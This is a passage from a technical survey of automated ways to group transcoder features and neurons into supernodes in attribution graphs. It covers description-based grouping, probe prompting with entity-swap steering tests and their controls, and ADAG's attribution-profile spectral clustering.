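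Patel and colleagues found these groups by searching the supernode names for the place name, then corrected the matches by hand. They removed false matches, such as one on "University" in "University of Budapest", and added ones the search had missed, such as "Portuguese" for Portugal. The search doesn't distinguish concept groups from say-X groups. In one of their examples, "say Islam" matches Islam. A "say Canada" group would therefore count as finding the intermediate step, even though it would be a competing answer.

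A group may also have the right name without the model having used it. To test this, Patel and colleagues scaled the activations of the matched groups to 0 and 2 times their original values. Any effect on the answer should be compared with the effect of scaling another group of similar size, as with the steering demonstration on the Dallas graph.

The 97 depends on the transcoder as well as the grouping, because a supernode for Canada can exist only if the transcoder has learned a Canada feature and that feature survives pruning. The refinement prompt also contributes, because it protects groups that represent an intermediate reasoning step, and the test checks for such a group.

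GPT-5 mini may also have simply recalled the answer from its training. Every language model of its size has learned that Toronto is in Canada, and the Dallas example is famous in this field. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that such recall is a problem when language models are tested against published circuits. They used Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the roles of attention heads, the units within attention layers, in six circuits that human researchers had already analysed. One circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Asked about this circuit without any experimental results, Claude listed the exact heads and their roles from memory. On another task it guessed something close to the published explanation.

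Haklay and colleagues then tested how much Claude relied on the evidence by mixing randomly shuffled results into the real ones. Accuracy barely changed until more than about 70% of the mixture was noise, then fell substantially, so memory alone could not account for the performance. The same check would work for the capitals test. If GPT-5 mini received descriptions from the wrong graph and still named a group "Canada", its success would depend little on the features.

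### Using neurons instead of transcoder features

Patel and colleagues ran an experiment for another purpose that also provides some evidence on this. They repeated the capitals test on graphs built from the model's own MLP neurons, again using GPT-5 mini and the same prompts. They had to collect their own activating texts for the neurons, matching the source and length of the texts used for the transcoder features. A neuron's activation, unlike a transcoder feature's, can be negative, so they described each neuron's positive and negative behaviour separately and labelled each node according to its sign in that graph.

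| Units in the graph | Average per graph | Placed in a supernode | Share grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 44.6 | 26.8 | 60.2% |
| MLP neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 21.6% |

For the question about the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph has a Vermont supernode and the neuron graph doesn't. GPT-5 mini was given the same question both times, and its training certainly covered the fact that Burlington is in Vermont. If it were adding the expected step from its training, it should have done so in both graphs. This is one example and doesn't rule out such additions elsewhere, but it suggests that the descriptions constrain GPT-5 mini's output.

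The neuron graphs can also omit competing answers. When the question is about the state containing Wilmington, whose capital is Dover, the transcoder graph has groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey that the neuron graph lacks.

Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons have no clean concept to describe, as expected if they are polysemantic. But the gap in the table probably overstates the difference. Patel and colleagues kept 150 neurons per graph so that the number placed in supernodes would be comparable, and a list of 150 includes more weak and irrelevant units than a list of 45. The method also groups a smaller share of longer lists in transcoder graphs. It groups only about 35% of the features in the reference graphs, which have about 585 each. The longer neuron list cannot explain the missing Vermont group, though, since it gave the method more chances to find one.

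### Searching 1,000 graphs for something interesting

Because automatic annotation takes little effort, Patel and colleagues also used it without a specific question in mind. They generated 1,000 attribution graphs from Wikipedia sentences cut off partway, annotated them all automatically, and used a language model to pick out the ones worth a person's attention. An earlier workshop version of the paper used 200 graphs.

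They chose sentences where Gemma's most likely next word was a content word, matched the real next word, and had a probability of no more than 0.8. For example, Gemma continues "Some of the best candidates for future deep" with "space" at a probability of about 0.44. Only a few percent of candidate positions passed, and each article could supply at most five. This filter avoids trivial predictions, but because every prediction is correct, a search over these graphs cannot show how the model arrives at a wrong answer.

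The judge scored each graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities:

- a hidden intermediate concept or a chain of reasoning steps
- several candidate answers or pathways operating in parallel
- concepts more abstract than the words in the prompt
- a mechanism that a knowledgeable person would not expect
- any other notable structure

This narrowed the 1,000 graphs to ten, two of which turned out to be interesting. Annotating all 1,000 by hand would take at least a thousand hours, so even two finds could be worth the effort. They are little evidence of how many interesting graphs the judge missed. To estimate that, people would have to review a sample of the other 990.

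For each graph, the judge receives the prompt, the predicted and correct answers, the model's confidence, the supernodes, and sample descriptions of the most influential features, but no edges. Its instructions reserve high scores for concepts that actually help produce the answer, but a list of group names can't show whether a concept does. A graph with groups for a city, a state and a capital looks like a chain of reasoning even if the state group has no effect on the output.

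The examples in the scoring instructions come mostly from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and include the Dallas chain and the planning of candidate words. Gemma-2-2B is much smaller and may not do all of these things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, features for possible rhymes were active in Claude before it wrote the second line of a couplet. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives the same couplet to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and reports no evidence of planning, although Gemma did complete the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports an interpretable rhyming circuit in larger models such as Qwen-3 14B, though even there the model begins the second line with little planning. A judge primed with Claude's behaviour could mistake an ordinary list of candidate words in Gemma for planning, so anything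 it flags needs testing by intervention.

### What the descriptions leave out

GPT-5 mini groups features using an identifier and a description for each one, and its instructions don't mention layers, token positions or edges. Influence affects only which features it sees first. Under one rule, each group should feel connected to at least one other group in the graph. Without the edges, GPT-5 mini can judge this only by whether the topics seem related.

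Leaving out layers can put features from early and late in the model in the same group. If an early Texas feature activates a later one with a similar description, both will probably go into the "Texas" supernode, and the step between them disappears from the graph. Token position raises a similar problem. A feature that fires both on "Dallas" and on the final "is" has one description, even though it may do different things in the two places.

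Haklay and colleagues also had a language model group components by their written descriptions, but separately for each token position, because components with the same role usually act at the same position. Patel and colleagues could easily add positions and layers to their list. Adding edges would be harder because, although a list of 585 descriptions fits in a prompt, 585 features form about 170,000 pairs, and a model would have difficulty reading even a pruned set of edges all at once.

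An alternative is to let a model look up the edges it needs. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that answers questions about a model, such as whether irrelevant features drive a prediction, by following edges through the attribution graph with software tools and steering features. On three safety-related tasks, the system matched or outperformed baselines that did not use the graph. It produces answers rather than supernodes, so these results don't show whether an agent would group features better.

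Haklay and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, though for attention heads rather than transcoder features. Their agent designed its own experiments for each component, making about 14 tool calls on average. It matched the human explanations about as well as a simpler version in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

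## Grouping by how features respond to probe prompts

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, by Birardi and Paulo, groups features by how they respond to new text written for each graph. Feature descriptions, by contrast, summarise texts that activated the feature in the past. A language model writes four or five short variations on the original prompt (the seed prompt), and a program records how strongly each feature fires on each token of these probes. Fixed rules then sort the features into groups without using the language model, so the same probes always produce the same groups. One graph takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single GPU, most of it spent measuring activations.

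### Probes and signatures

The program starts with the features that together account for 95% of the total influence (1,182 features in the Dallas graph). The language model lists the concepts behind the seed prompt, such as Dallas, Texas and "capital", and writes probes that cover them. Two probes for the Dallas prompt are "entity: A city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "entity: The capital city of Texas is Austin". Another describes a seat of government and ends with "is the capital city". The probes keep small words like "is" and change the content around them.

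Suppose two features both fire strongly on "Dallas" in the seed prompt. Across the probes, one nearly always peaks on "Dallas", while the other peaks sometimes on "Dallas" and sometimes on "is", "city" or "state". The first is probably a Dallas feature and the second probably isn't, but the seed prompt alone wouldn't show the difference.

To make this comparison automatically, the program finds each feature's peak token in each probe, ignoring the marker at the start of every text. It also computes sparsity, the fraction of tokens on which the feature is inactive. It uses a fixed list of about 87 English function words, such as "is", "the" and "of", to separate functional tokens from semantic ones, which carry content. The program then summarizes each feature's results across all the probes. Birardi and Paulo call this summary the feature's cross-prompt activation signature.

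| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Peak consistency | share of probes in which the feature peaks on the same token |
| Distinct peaks | number of different tokens on which it peaks |
| Functional share | share of probes in which it peaks on a functional token |
| Functional confidence | peak consistency where the peaks are functional tokens |
| Semantic confidence | peak consistency where the peaks are semantic tokens |
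| Median sparsity | the middle value of sparsity across the probes |

These measures depend on how the language model words the probes. In an early run on the Dallas prompt, with 40 features and five probes, 27% of the recorded peaks fell on "entity" or on the colon after it. Neither token occurs in the seed prompt, so those peaks show how a feature responds to the probe's format. Another 43% fell on "is", and only 20% fell on content words such as "city", "capital" and "state".

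### The four roles

The rules assign each feature one of four roles, using these measures and the layer the feature reads from.

| Role | Typical behaviour | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | responds to one particular word | peak consistency of at least 0.80 and no more than one distinct peak |
| Concept | responds to content words | semantic confidence of at least 0.50, or layer 3 or earlier |
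| Relationship | fires diffusely across a phrase | median sparsity below 0.45 |
| Say-X | promotes a coming word | functional share of at least 50%, functional confidence of at least 0.90, and layer 7 or later |

A feature that meets none of the conditions defaults to the dictionary role. When a feature could fit more than one role, a weighted score determines its role: 40% peak consistency, 30% confidence in the category, 20% whether the layer is typical for the role, and 10% sparsity.

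The layer conditions separate features that have different roles but the same activation pattern. In the early Dallas run, seven features in layer 0 peaked on "is" in every probe. A say-X feature can do the same, but a feature in layer 0 depends on little more than the token itself, so the rules classify these seven as features for the word "is". The cutoff at layer 7 is a judgment based on manual inspection, and the rules would misclassify a say-X feature in layer 5 or 6.

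### Naming features and forming supernodes

Dictionary and concept features take the name of the content word on which they fire most strongly. Relationship features are harder to name because they fire on many words, so the program adds up each feature's activation on every content word across the probes and uses the word with the highest total. It gave the name "(Texas) related" to feature 12928 in layer 1, which Neuronpedia had automatically labeled "AssemblyCulture". One of the feature's top texts is a Texas government document that mentions both Texas and Austin, which supports the new name. But the totals were close, at 101 for "Texas", 91 for "Dallas", 91 for "state" and 75 for "capital", and the feature's peaks fell on the probes' opening words, such as "entity" and "attribute". The description "fires on most words in questions about places" would fit these numbers about as well.

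Feature 74108, in layer 20, is a strong example of the method. It fires where the context makes "capital" a likely next word, and the program names it "Say (capital)". From the seed prompt alone, where it fires on the final "is", it could be mistaken for a detector of that word. Across the probes, it fires on both "is" and "the", and its activation is highest immediately before "capital". The model reads from left to right, so the feature can't be responding to "capital" itself.

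To find the X in a say-X name, the program starts from the functional token on which the feature peaks and looks for the nearest content word within seven tokens. The direction depends on the token:

- From "is", "the" and most prepositions, it searches forward.
- From "of", it should search backward, because "of" in "capital of Texas" belongs with "capital". The November 2025 version of the code searched forward here, a fault that the documentation acknowledges.
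- From "and", "or" and punctuation, it searches both ways and takes the nearer word.

A feature that peaks on "is" in the probe "The capital city of Texas is Austin" gets the name "Say (Austin)", after the word that follows. The seed prompt ends at "is", so this name has to come from a probe. When a name has several tokens, the program keeps only the first, so New York becomes "New".

This procedure never checks which output tokens a feature promotes. If the probes put "Austin" after "is", the procedure could give the name "Say (Austin)" to a feature that fires on "is" before any city. The language model that wrote the probes already had the answer, so the expected answer can influence the labels, much as GPT-5 mini could have named a "Canada" group from facts learned in training. Patel and colleagues' descriptions do include the promoted tokens, and combining the two kinds of evidence would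 be an obvious improvement.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A graph typically has 30 to 50 supernodes, compared with an average of 6.6 in the hand-annotated reference graphs. In the Dallas graph, eight supernodes tied to the concepts in the question contain 458 of the 1,182 features. Once a feature has its role, its layer doesn't limit which supernode it can join, so early and late features end up together, as they do when GPT-5 mini groups by description. In the early run, the "Say (Austin)" group covered layers 7 to 22 and the "Texas" group covered layers 0 to 20.

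Because the names come from a fixed procedure, they can be compared across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found this difficult with hand-built groups. The Dallas graph and the corresponding Oakland graph share 119 features with the same supernode name, and these carry about half of the influence in each graph. Another 29 features appear in both graphs under different names. Of these, 25 change names as the new question requires, including 15 that go from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)".

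When two graphs share a feature, its two names are unrelated in 7% of cases for questions about US states and in 40% for questions about books. Birardi and Paulo suspect that their keyword matching handles literary names badly.

### Swapping one entity for another

A name like "Say (Austin)" is a prediction about what the feature does, and Birardi and Paulo test such predictions with entity swaps. While the model processes a question about one entity, the source, their program suppresses the source's supernodes and amplifies those for another entity, the target. It then checks whether the model gives the target's answer. If the question is about Dallas and the target is Oakland, the model should answer "Sacramento".

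Each supernode for a question belongs to the input, intermediate or answer field. For the Dallas question, these fields are the city, Texas and Austin. By default, the program multiplies the source features by −2, which is a stronger change than ablation, and the target features by 20. Attention patterns can change during the run.

The tests cover four domains:

- USA asks for the capitals of states.
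- Books asks about literature, with authors as the answers.
- Products asks for founders, such as Mark Zuckerberg for Facebook.
- Paintings asks for a painter's first name.

Each entity serves as the source for every other, so the 50 states give 50 × 49 = 2,450 pairs. Books and Paintings have 90 pairs each and Products has 132. Birardi and Paulo report 45,596 interventions in total, including repeated runs under different settings.

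A swap succeeds if the steered text contains the target answer, starts with a piece of it, or contains one of its content words. For example, "Mark" is enough for Mark Zuckerberg and "Harper" for Nelle Harper Lee. This rule replaced a stricter one that rejected many correct answers because of tokenisation or punctuation. It is lenient, but the same rule applies to the controls.

| Condition | USA | Books | Products | Paintings |
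|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled supernodes, best field subset, tuned strength | 72.8% | 77.8% | 41.7% | 18.9% |
| Labelled supernodes, all three fields, fixed strength | 31.4% | 6.7% | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| Random features, fixed strength | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Random features, tuned strength | 0.7% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Highest-influence features, tuned strength | 4.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

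The headline results in the top row come from a search. For each pair of entities, Birardi and Paulo tried all seven non-empty subsets of the three fields (input only, input and answer, and so on) at the default strength and at a tuned one, then kept the best of these 14 runs, judged first by success. The 72.8% is therefore the share of pairs for which at least one of the 14 runs worked. Amplifying all the labelled groups at the default strength would succeed on 31.4% of the USA pairs and only 6.7% of the Books pairs.

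Selecting runs by outcome is a reasonable way to test whether the features *can* produce the answer, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a given swap will work when nobody knows the best settings beforehand.

### Why the input field gets in the way

Most of the gap between the top two rows comes from choosing the fields. Tuning the strength adds 2 to 12 percentage points, depending on the domain. The best runs usually leave out the input field, even though the question is about the city.

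In the swap from Dallas to Oakland, the California and Sacramento features already carry everything the model needs to answer. Adding Oakland features gives the model no new information about the answer, but it introduces many strongly amplified features, some of which compete with the answer. In one set of swaps, the target question was about Tulsa, whose state capital is Oklahoma City. At strength 20, the model typically produced a garbage token and then "Oklahoma, is Tulsa", naming the input city instead of the capital. At strength 5, the model correctly continued to Oklahoma City, and 37 of the 42 pairs of this kind recovered.

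Amplified input features also disturb the features that both questions share, which Birardi and Paulo call the scaffold. In the USA graphs, the scaffold carries about 75% of the influence in the early layers but only 16% in the late layers, where the model determines its answer. In the Books graphs, it carries 4% in the late layers. A smaller scaffold does less to keep the model stable during an intervention, which may be why Books gains most from a careful choice of fields.

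The changes in logits (the scores a model gives to each possible next token before turning them into probabilities) fit this explanation. Birardi and Paulo define a clean redirection as one in which the target's logit rises, the source's falls and the target overtakes the source. At the first output position, 8.9% of USA pairs show a clean redirection with all three fields, compared with 34.9% with the best subset. The share of runs in which both logits drop and the target stays behind the source falls from 19.4% to 9.1%.

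Clean redirection is still rarer than success. Nearly two-thirds of the USA pairs don't show it at the first position even with the best subset, so many of the successes must come from runs where the target's logit didn't rise there. In those runs, the intervention lowers the logits of both answers, the source's by more, and the target either ranks first or appears a few tokens later. The model does end up with the predicted answer, but less directly than if the intervention simply turned Texas off and California on.

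### Tuning the strength

An intervention at strength 20 can disrupt the model so much that it no longer gives a sensible answer. The program detects this with the KL divergence, which measures how much the steered distribution over next tokens differs from the unsteered one. In 30 runs on the USA prompts, the swap succeeded in 7 of the 19 runs with a KL divergence below 12 and in none of the 11 runs at 12 or above.

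Between strengths of 5 and 20, the KL divergence rises almost linearly for most pairs, so two runs are enough to predict it. For the swap from Kansas to Oklahoma, it is about 8.28 + 0.318*M*, where *M* is the strength. At the default strength of 20 this gives 14.6, which is above the limit of 12. The line reaches 12 at a strength of about 11.7. The program takes 80% of that for safety, rounds down, and reruns the swap at 9.

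Lowering the strength doesn't fix every pair. From Hawaii to Oklahoma, the line for predicted disturbance starts at 13.7, so the disturbance is too large at any strength. Other pairs need a high strength, and the target loses its advantage at lower ones. The remaining failures are unrelated to strength and occur because the group's features represent something other than its label.

### What the controls rule out

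Strongly steering many features will change a model's answer whether or not their labels are right. To measure this effect, Birardi and Paulo steered random features from outside the labelled supernodes, matching the labelled set in number and in distribution across layers. Steering the random features removed the source's answer in 83% of the USA runs, compared with 93% for the labelled features. In the other three domains, the random features removed the source's answer more often than the labelled features (88% compared with 64% for Books).

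An analyst who suppresses a Texas group and sees "Austin" disappear therefore learns very little about the label. Getting the model to say "Sacramento" is far better evidence, because the random features almost never produced the target's answer. For the same reason, the steering demonstration on Neuronpedia, where adding a California feature gave "Sacramento", is better evidence than the results from suppression alone.

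In the USA results, the success rates reported for the random control are inconsistent. Birardi and Paulo ran three random sets per pair and kept the best result, including the runs at the fixed default strength. Individual runs at that strength succeeded 4.6% of the time (about 338 of 7,350), so the best of three should succeed at least that often, but they report 0.7%. One of the two figures may predate the more lenient scoring rule. Even if every successful run belonged to a different pair, the best-of-three rate from these runs would be 14%. That is still far below the 72.8% it is compared with, but the claim of a hundredfold advantage over chance depends on the inconsistent 0.7% figure.

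Matching the number of features doesn't control for influence, and the labelled features may simply have more influence on the output. In a second control, Birardi and Paulo took the highest-influence features in the graph for each pair until their total influence matched that of the labelled features. This set worked for 4.2% of the USA pairs. Only the labelled features worked in 1,686 pairs, and only the high-influence features worked in 5.

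High-influence features tend to be generic. Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect questions about six other companies to Facebook using only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features in a group of 67, at strengths from 20 to 200, but no run succeeded. For Alibaba, steering with the single most influential feature produced a sentence about Alibaba's founder, ten features produced a programming token, and all 67 produced "Mark Zuckerberg". A company's identity seems to be spread over many weak features, which favours steering a group over steering a few prominent nodes.

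The labelled features get more attempts than either control, with 14 runs per pair against six for the random control and a single set of features, with a strength search, for the influence control. The choice of subset made a large difference in a side experiment with Austin as the only target. The 200 most influential features worked from 82% of the other states when the program could use its own labels to pick subsets of them, but from 2% as a single unlabelled set.

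This is good evidence that the labels are informative, because without them nobody would know which subset to steer. But trying seven subsets might raise the success rate of any features, even random ones. Two results suggest otherwise. None of the 270 random runs for Books succeeded, so a few more attempts would probably not bring the control near 77.8%. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels of the hand-picked features from the public Dallas graph and ran the full search over seven subsets and strengths, steering failed from all 49 source states. With the correct labels, the hand-picked features did about as well as the program's own groups. A control that gave random features the same choice of seven subsets in all four domains would settle the question.

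### Uneven results across domains

The abstract of the conference version reports the predicted steering behaviour in all four domains. The results support this well for USA and Books, but less well for Products. The Products comparison with the influence control also appears to cover fewer pairs than the stated 132. The labelled features score 50.0% in that comparison, not 41.7%, and the reported counts are consistent only with 90 pairs.

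The Paintings results hardly support the claim. In the influence comparison, the labelled features win 16.1% of 56 pairs and the high-influence features win 7.1%, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23). The effect is also small. Birardi and Paulo measure how far the target's logit rises above that of every other answer in the domain at its best point. For Paintings, this margin is 1.50 with the labelled features at fixed strength and 1.27 with tuned random features. For USA, the corresponding margins are 2.86 and −1.23.

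This is partly due to the choice of question. The answer to a painting question is a first name such as "Claude" or "Pablo", and features for "Claude" have many associations outside painting. The group for the painter and the group for the first name also overlap, so choosing between fields makes less difference. Error nodes make up 17% of the nodes in these graphs, the highest share of any domain, so more of the computation can't be grouped.

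Among USA runs where both logits fell but the target overtook the source, Birardi and Paulo also checked whether the target's logit later rose above its unsteered level. It did in 92% of labelled runs and 29% of random ones. In Books, the figures were 92% and 89%, because with few possible answers almost any large disturbance lifts the target at some point. They therefore demoted the measure to a supporting role and rely on the size of the margin instead. This is a reason for caution about any steering result from state capitals alone.

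### Whether there are four kinds of feature

A person set the thresholds that define the four roles by hand, after days of printing out and annotating activations. To check whether the features fall naturally into four groups, Birardi and Paulo ran clustering algorithms on the signatures of about 8,000 features from all four domains. None of the algorithms gave four clusters. One found 13, another levelled off at 8, and a third pointed to 10.

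The adjusted Rand index was used to compare the clusters with the roles. It is 1 when two groupings of the same items agree completely and about 0 when they agree only by chance. The index was 0.51 overall when the data was forced into four clusters and about 0.62 for the ten-cluster solution. So the roles are a coarse version of a finer structure. Say-X and relationship features form compact clusters, but the dictionary role splits into two populations, probably because it also includes the features that fit no other role.

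Agreement with the natural clusters doesn't predict how well steering works. The agreement index is 0.60 for Products and 0.35 for USA, yet swaps succeed more often for USA. The clusters group features that fire similarly on a few probes, so ten clusters may not correspond to ten different functions. A finer set of roles would also have to be validated by the swap test.

When Birardi and Paulo moved each main threshold up or down by 10%, only 0.05% to 1.5% of features changed role. Some of this stability comes from using five probes, because a share can then only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and a threshold of 0.90 has the same effect as one of 0.81 or 0.99. Nobody has reported how much the success rate of the swaps depends on the thresholds or on the choice of probes, which could matter more.

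### The November 2025 version and the method's scope

The evidence for probe prompting changed a great deal between the first preprint (November 2025) and the June 2026 version. The first version used five graphs and no interventions. Its main evidence was a comparison with two simple clustering methods on one graph, for the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport. One method clustered features by how similar their activations were on the seed prompt, and the other by layer and influence.

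| Measure | Probe prompting | Activation similarity | Layer and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a group's features peaking on the group's most common token | 0.425 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
| Similarity of activation patterns within groups | 0.762 | 0.130 | 0.415 |
| Silhouette (compactness and separation of groups) | 0.124 | −0.386 | 0.707 |

The first two measures favour probe prompting almost by definition, because the method groups features by their peak tokens and firing patterns across probes. The silhouette score favours clustering by layer and influence for a similar reason. Completeness and replacement scores were nearly the same for all three methods, as expected, because all three pinned the same features. The comparison shows that grouping by activation on a single prompt gives poor groups, but it provides little evidence about whether the better-looking groups match what the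 model does. The swap tests in the later version provide far stronger evidence.

The later version also corrects a result from the November version, which reported that 64% of the Dallas features transferred to the Oakland graph, mostly those in early layers, and suggested that early layers hold general structure while late layers hold the specific answer. Using all 50 states, Birardi and Paulo found that Dallas and Oakland are an unusually similar pair, at about the 93rd percentile, and that typical figures are 10 to 15 points lower. The difference between layers remains, with two USA graphs sharing on average 54% of their features in the early layers and 29% in the late ones. The pattern is much weaker for Paintings, at 30% and 21%.

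The swap tests in all four domains used one small model and short English prompts asking for a fact that depends on an intermediate one. The method relies on a word like "is" coming just before the answer. When Birardi tried English probes on a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", he got no usable groups. Adding French probes and French function words helped, but the groups still needed manual corrections. Code and arithmetic would each need their own list of functional tokens, perhaps with "=" in place of "is", and probes that vary the numbers instead of the names.

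## Grouping by what drives a feature and what it changes

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by their role in the graph itself, whereas descriptions and probe prompts characterise a feature mainly by the texts it responds to. For each feature, it calculates how much each prompt token contributed to the feature's activation, and how much the feature promoted or suppressed each likely output token. It calls these two measurements the feature's attribution profile and puts features with similar profiles in the same supernode.

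ADAG ("Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs") traces the circuit, forms the groups and labels them automatically, but a person chooses the number of groups. The features in all its experiments are MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, though the grouping step would also accept transcoder features.

### Tracing a circuit through neurons

Most circuit researchers avoid neurons because they are typically polysemantic. An MLP layer computes thousands of neuron activations and then mixes them into a shorter output vector, each entry of which blends many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were wrong to use this output vector instead of the activations themselves. When they used the activations, their circuits became about 100 times smaller on a benchmark of subject-verb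 agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are".

On this benchmark, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly while every other neuron was held at its average activation. A neuron graph also has no error nodes, because it doesn't replace the MLP layers with a transcoder. But a small circuit can still be hard to read. When Patel and colleagues grouped neurons by their descriptions, about four-fifths did not end up in any supernode.

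ADAG gives each neuron $f$ an attribution score:

$$\alpha_f = a_f\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial a_f}$$

Here $a_f$ is the neuron's activation and $T$ is the sum of the five highest output logits. The program keeps a neuron if its score is at least 0.5% of $T$. As in transcoder graphs, the calculation freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. It also freezes the nonlinearity inside each neuron, which a transcoder would replace.

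The program must also correct for the fact that a neuron's activation in Llama is the product of two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose the activation is 2*x* × 3*x* = 6*x*². At *x* = 1, the activation is 6 but the gradient is 12, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives twice the right amount. The program therefore halves the gradient at each such product. Otherwise, a contribution that passed through three MLP layers would be eight times too large.

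On the Dallas question, this procedure found 257 neurons. In their earlier paper, Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups. (The eight-group version used for later comparisons adds "location" and "say a location".) The six groups left out more than 90% of the circuit's neurons, and the researchers named a principled way of clustering neurons as one of the main things still missing.

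### Attribution profiles

An attribution profile consists of two lists of numbers for each prompt. The input attribution has one entry for each prompt token $i$, and the output contribution has one entry for each candidate output token $j$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(f)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a_f}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Contrib}(f)_j = a_f\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial a_f}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ when it enters the model, and $y_j$ is the logit of output token $j$. Neurons can have negative activations, but because the contribution is multiplied by $a_f$, a positive value always means that the neuron raised the token's logit on this prompt. The gradients also include indirect paths through other neurons, so two neurons can have similar profiles without sharing any strong edges.

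Suppose a neuron fires on the last token of the Dallas question. A list of the texts that activate it most would highlight that token and perhaps similar ones, such as colons and question marks. Its input attribution might show that most of the activation came from the word "Dallas" several tokens earlier. If its output contribution is positive for "Austin" and "Texas", a reader has a fair idea of its role without seeing any other text.

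Arora and colleagues use the term "locality bias" for the assumption that it is enough to know where a feature fires and which tokens it promotes directly. To test this assumption, they took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama and found the 20 texts that activated each one most strongly, separately for positive and negative activations. They then calculated how much of the input attribution fell on the eight preceding tokens. These tokens explained the neurons' activations well only in the first three layers, and less and less in later ones.

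Output effects also often occur at later token positions, mainly for the early layers. Across 100 web documents, the researchers found that the layer-0 neuron contributing most to each correct next token was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half of the time.

These results show that the text immediately around a feature's activation often leaves out what caused the feature to fire. The ADAG paper doesn't compare its clusters with clusters of descriptions on the same graph, so the results don't show that profiles lead to better groups than descriptions do. An analyst who reads whole excerpts also sees the distant words, but the excerpts don't mark which ones mattered.

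Profiles also omit some inputs. Because attention is frozen, as in other attribution graphs, they leave out any token that mattered only by directing the model's attention to other tokens. The program also ignores the marker that opens every text, which receives most of the input attribution in later layers, so the profiles of late neurons describe only the minority of their input that comes from actual words. The researchers suspect that the marker's large share is related to attention sinks, where a model directs spare attention to the first token.

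### Scoring how similar two neurons are

For two neurons in the same prompt, the program computes two cosine similarities, one between their input attributions and one between their output contributions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites. The program sets negative values to zero and combines the two numbers with a harmonic mean:

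$$s = \frac{2\,p\,q}{p + q}, \qquad p = \max(0, \cos_{\mathrm{Attr}}),\quad q = \max(0, \cos_{\mathrm{Contrib}})$$

Suppose "Dallas" drives two neurons, giving them an input similarity of 0.9, but one mostly raises "Austin" and the other mostly raises "The", giving them an output similarity of 0.1. The ordinary mean of the two similarities is 0.5, which makes the neurons look moderately alike, while the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.18. If one neuron instead raises the tokens that the other lowers, with an output similarity of −0.8, the score is 0, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.05. The harmonic mean is high only when both similarities are high, which helps keep neurons with opposite effects out of the same cluster.

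The final similarity between two neurons is the average of $s$ over the prompts in which both neurons remain after pruning, or 0 if there are no such prompts. Clustering over many prompts gives every graph the same set of groups, so an analyst can check whether a supernode from the Dallas graph also appears in the California graph, which is hard to do with hand-built groups.

However, the average ignores prompts in which only one of the two neurons appears. A neuron for the city of Dallas and a neuron for Texas might both be active in the Dallas question, driven by the same word and promoting the same answers. If the dataset also had a question about Houston, the Texas neuron would probably appear there without the Dallas neuron, which is good evidence that they represent different things. But the Houston question wouldn't enter their average, so their score would stay the same. Similarly,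 a pair that shares one prompt out of 50 can score as highly as a pair that shares all 50.

Cosine similarity also ignores magnitude. A neuron that contributes a great deal to "Austin" and one that contributes very little can have identical profiles, so a cluster's size is a poor guide to its importance.

### Spectral clustering

The similarity scores form a matrix $A$ with one row and one column for each neuron. Spectral clustering treats this matrix as a network with weighted connections and looks for groups that are strongly connected inside and weakly connected to the rest. It uses the normalised Laplacian:

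$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each neuron's total similarity to all neurons. The algorithm finds the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues, uses them as coordinates for the neurons, and runs *k*-means, a standard algorithm that assigns points to the nearest of $k$ centres.

An example with four neurons shows why this works. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8, neurons 3 and 4 also have 0.8, and every other pair has 0.1. Each neuron has a similarity of 1 with itself, so each row adds up to 2. The eigenvalues of $L$ are then 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The eigenvector for 0 is the same for all four neurons, and the eigenvector for 0.2 is positive for neurons 1 and 2 and negative for neurons 3 and 4. With $k$ = 2, these coordinates put neurons 1 and 2 at one point and neurons 3 and 4 at another, so *k*-means can easily separate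 the two pairs.

In this example, the jump from 0.2 to 0.9 suggests two groups, and analysts often choose $k$ by looking for such a gap. Arora and colleagues chose it by hand, using 64 clusters for a set of 50 questions about state capitals, 20 for a study of harmful medical advice, and 256 for addition problems. Setting $k$ determines how finely the neurons are divided across the whole dataset, whereas an analyst grouping neurons by hand can decide this for each claim.

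Spectral clustering also cannot leave a neuron ungrouped, so every neuron that survives pruning goes into a cluster, whether or not it resembles the others there. In the Dallas graph, this produces many weak supernodes for other states and their capitals, such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Las Vegas Nevada". For readability, the main diagram shows only the 50 strongest edges between clusters and leaves out any cluster without one of these edges.

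### Comparison with simpler clustering

No automatic method existed to compare with, so the researchers decided what they wanted from a supernode and measured that. They wanted clusters to contain neurons with similar functions, to be of similar size, and not to mix neurons with opposite effects on the output. The measures are:

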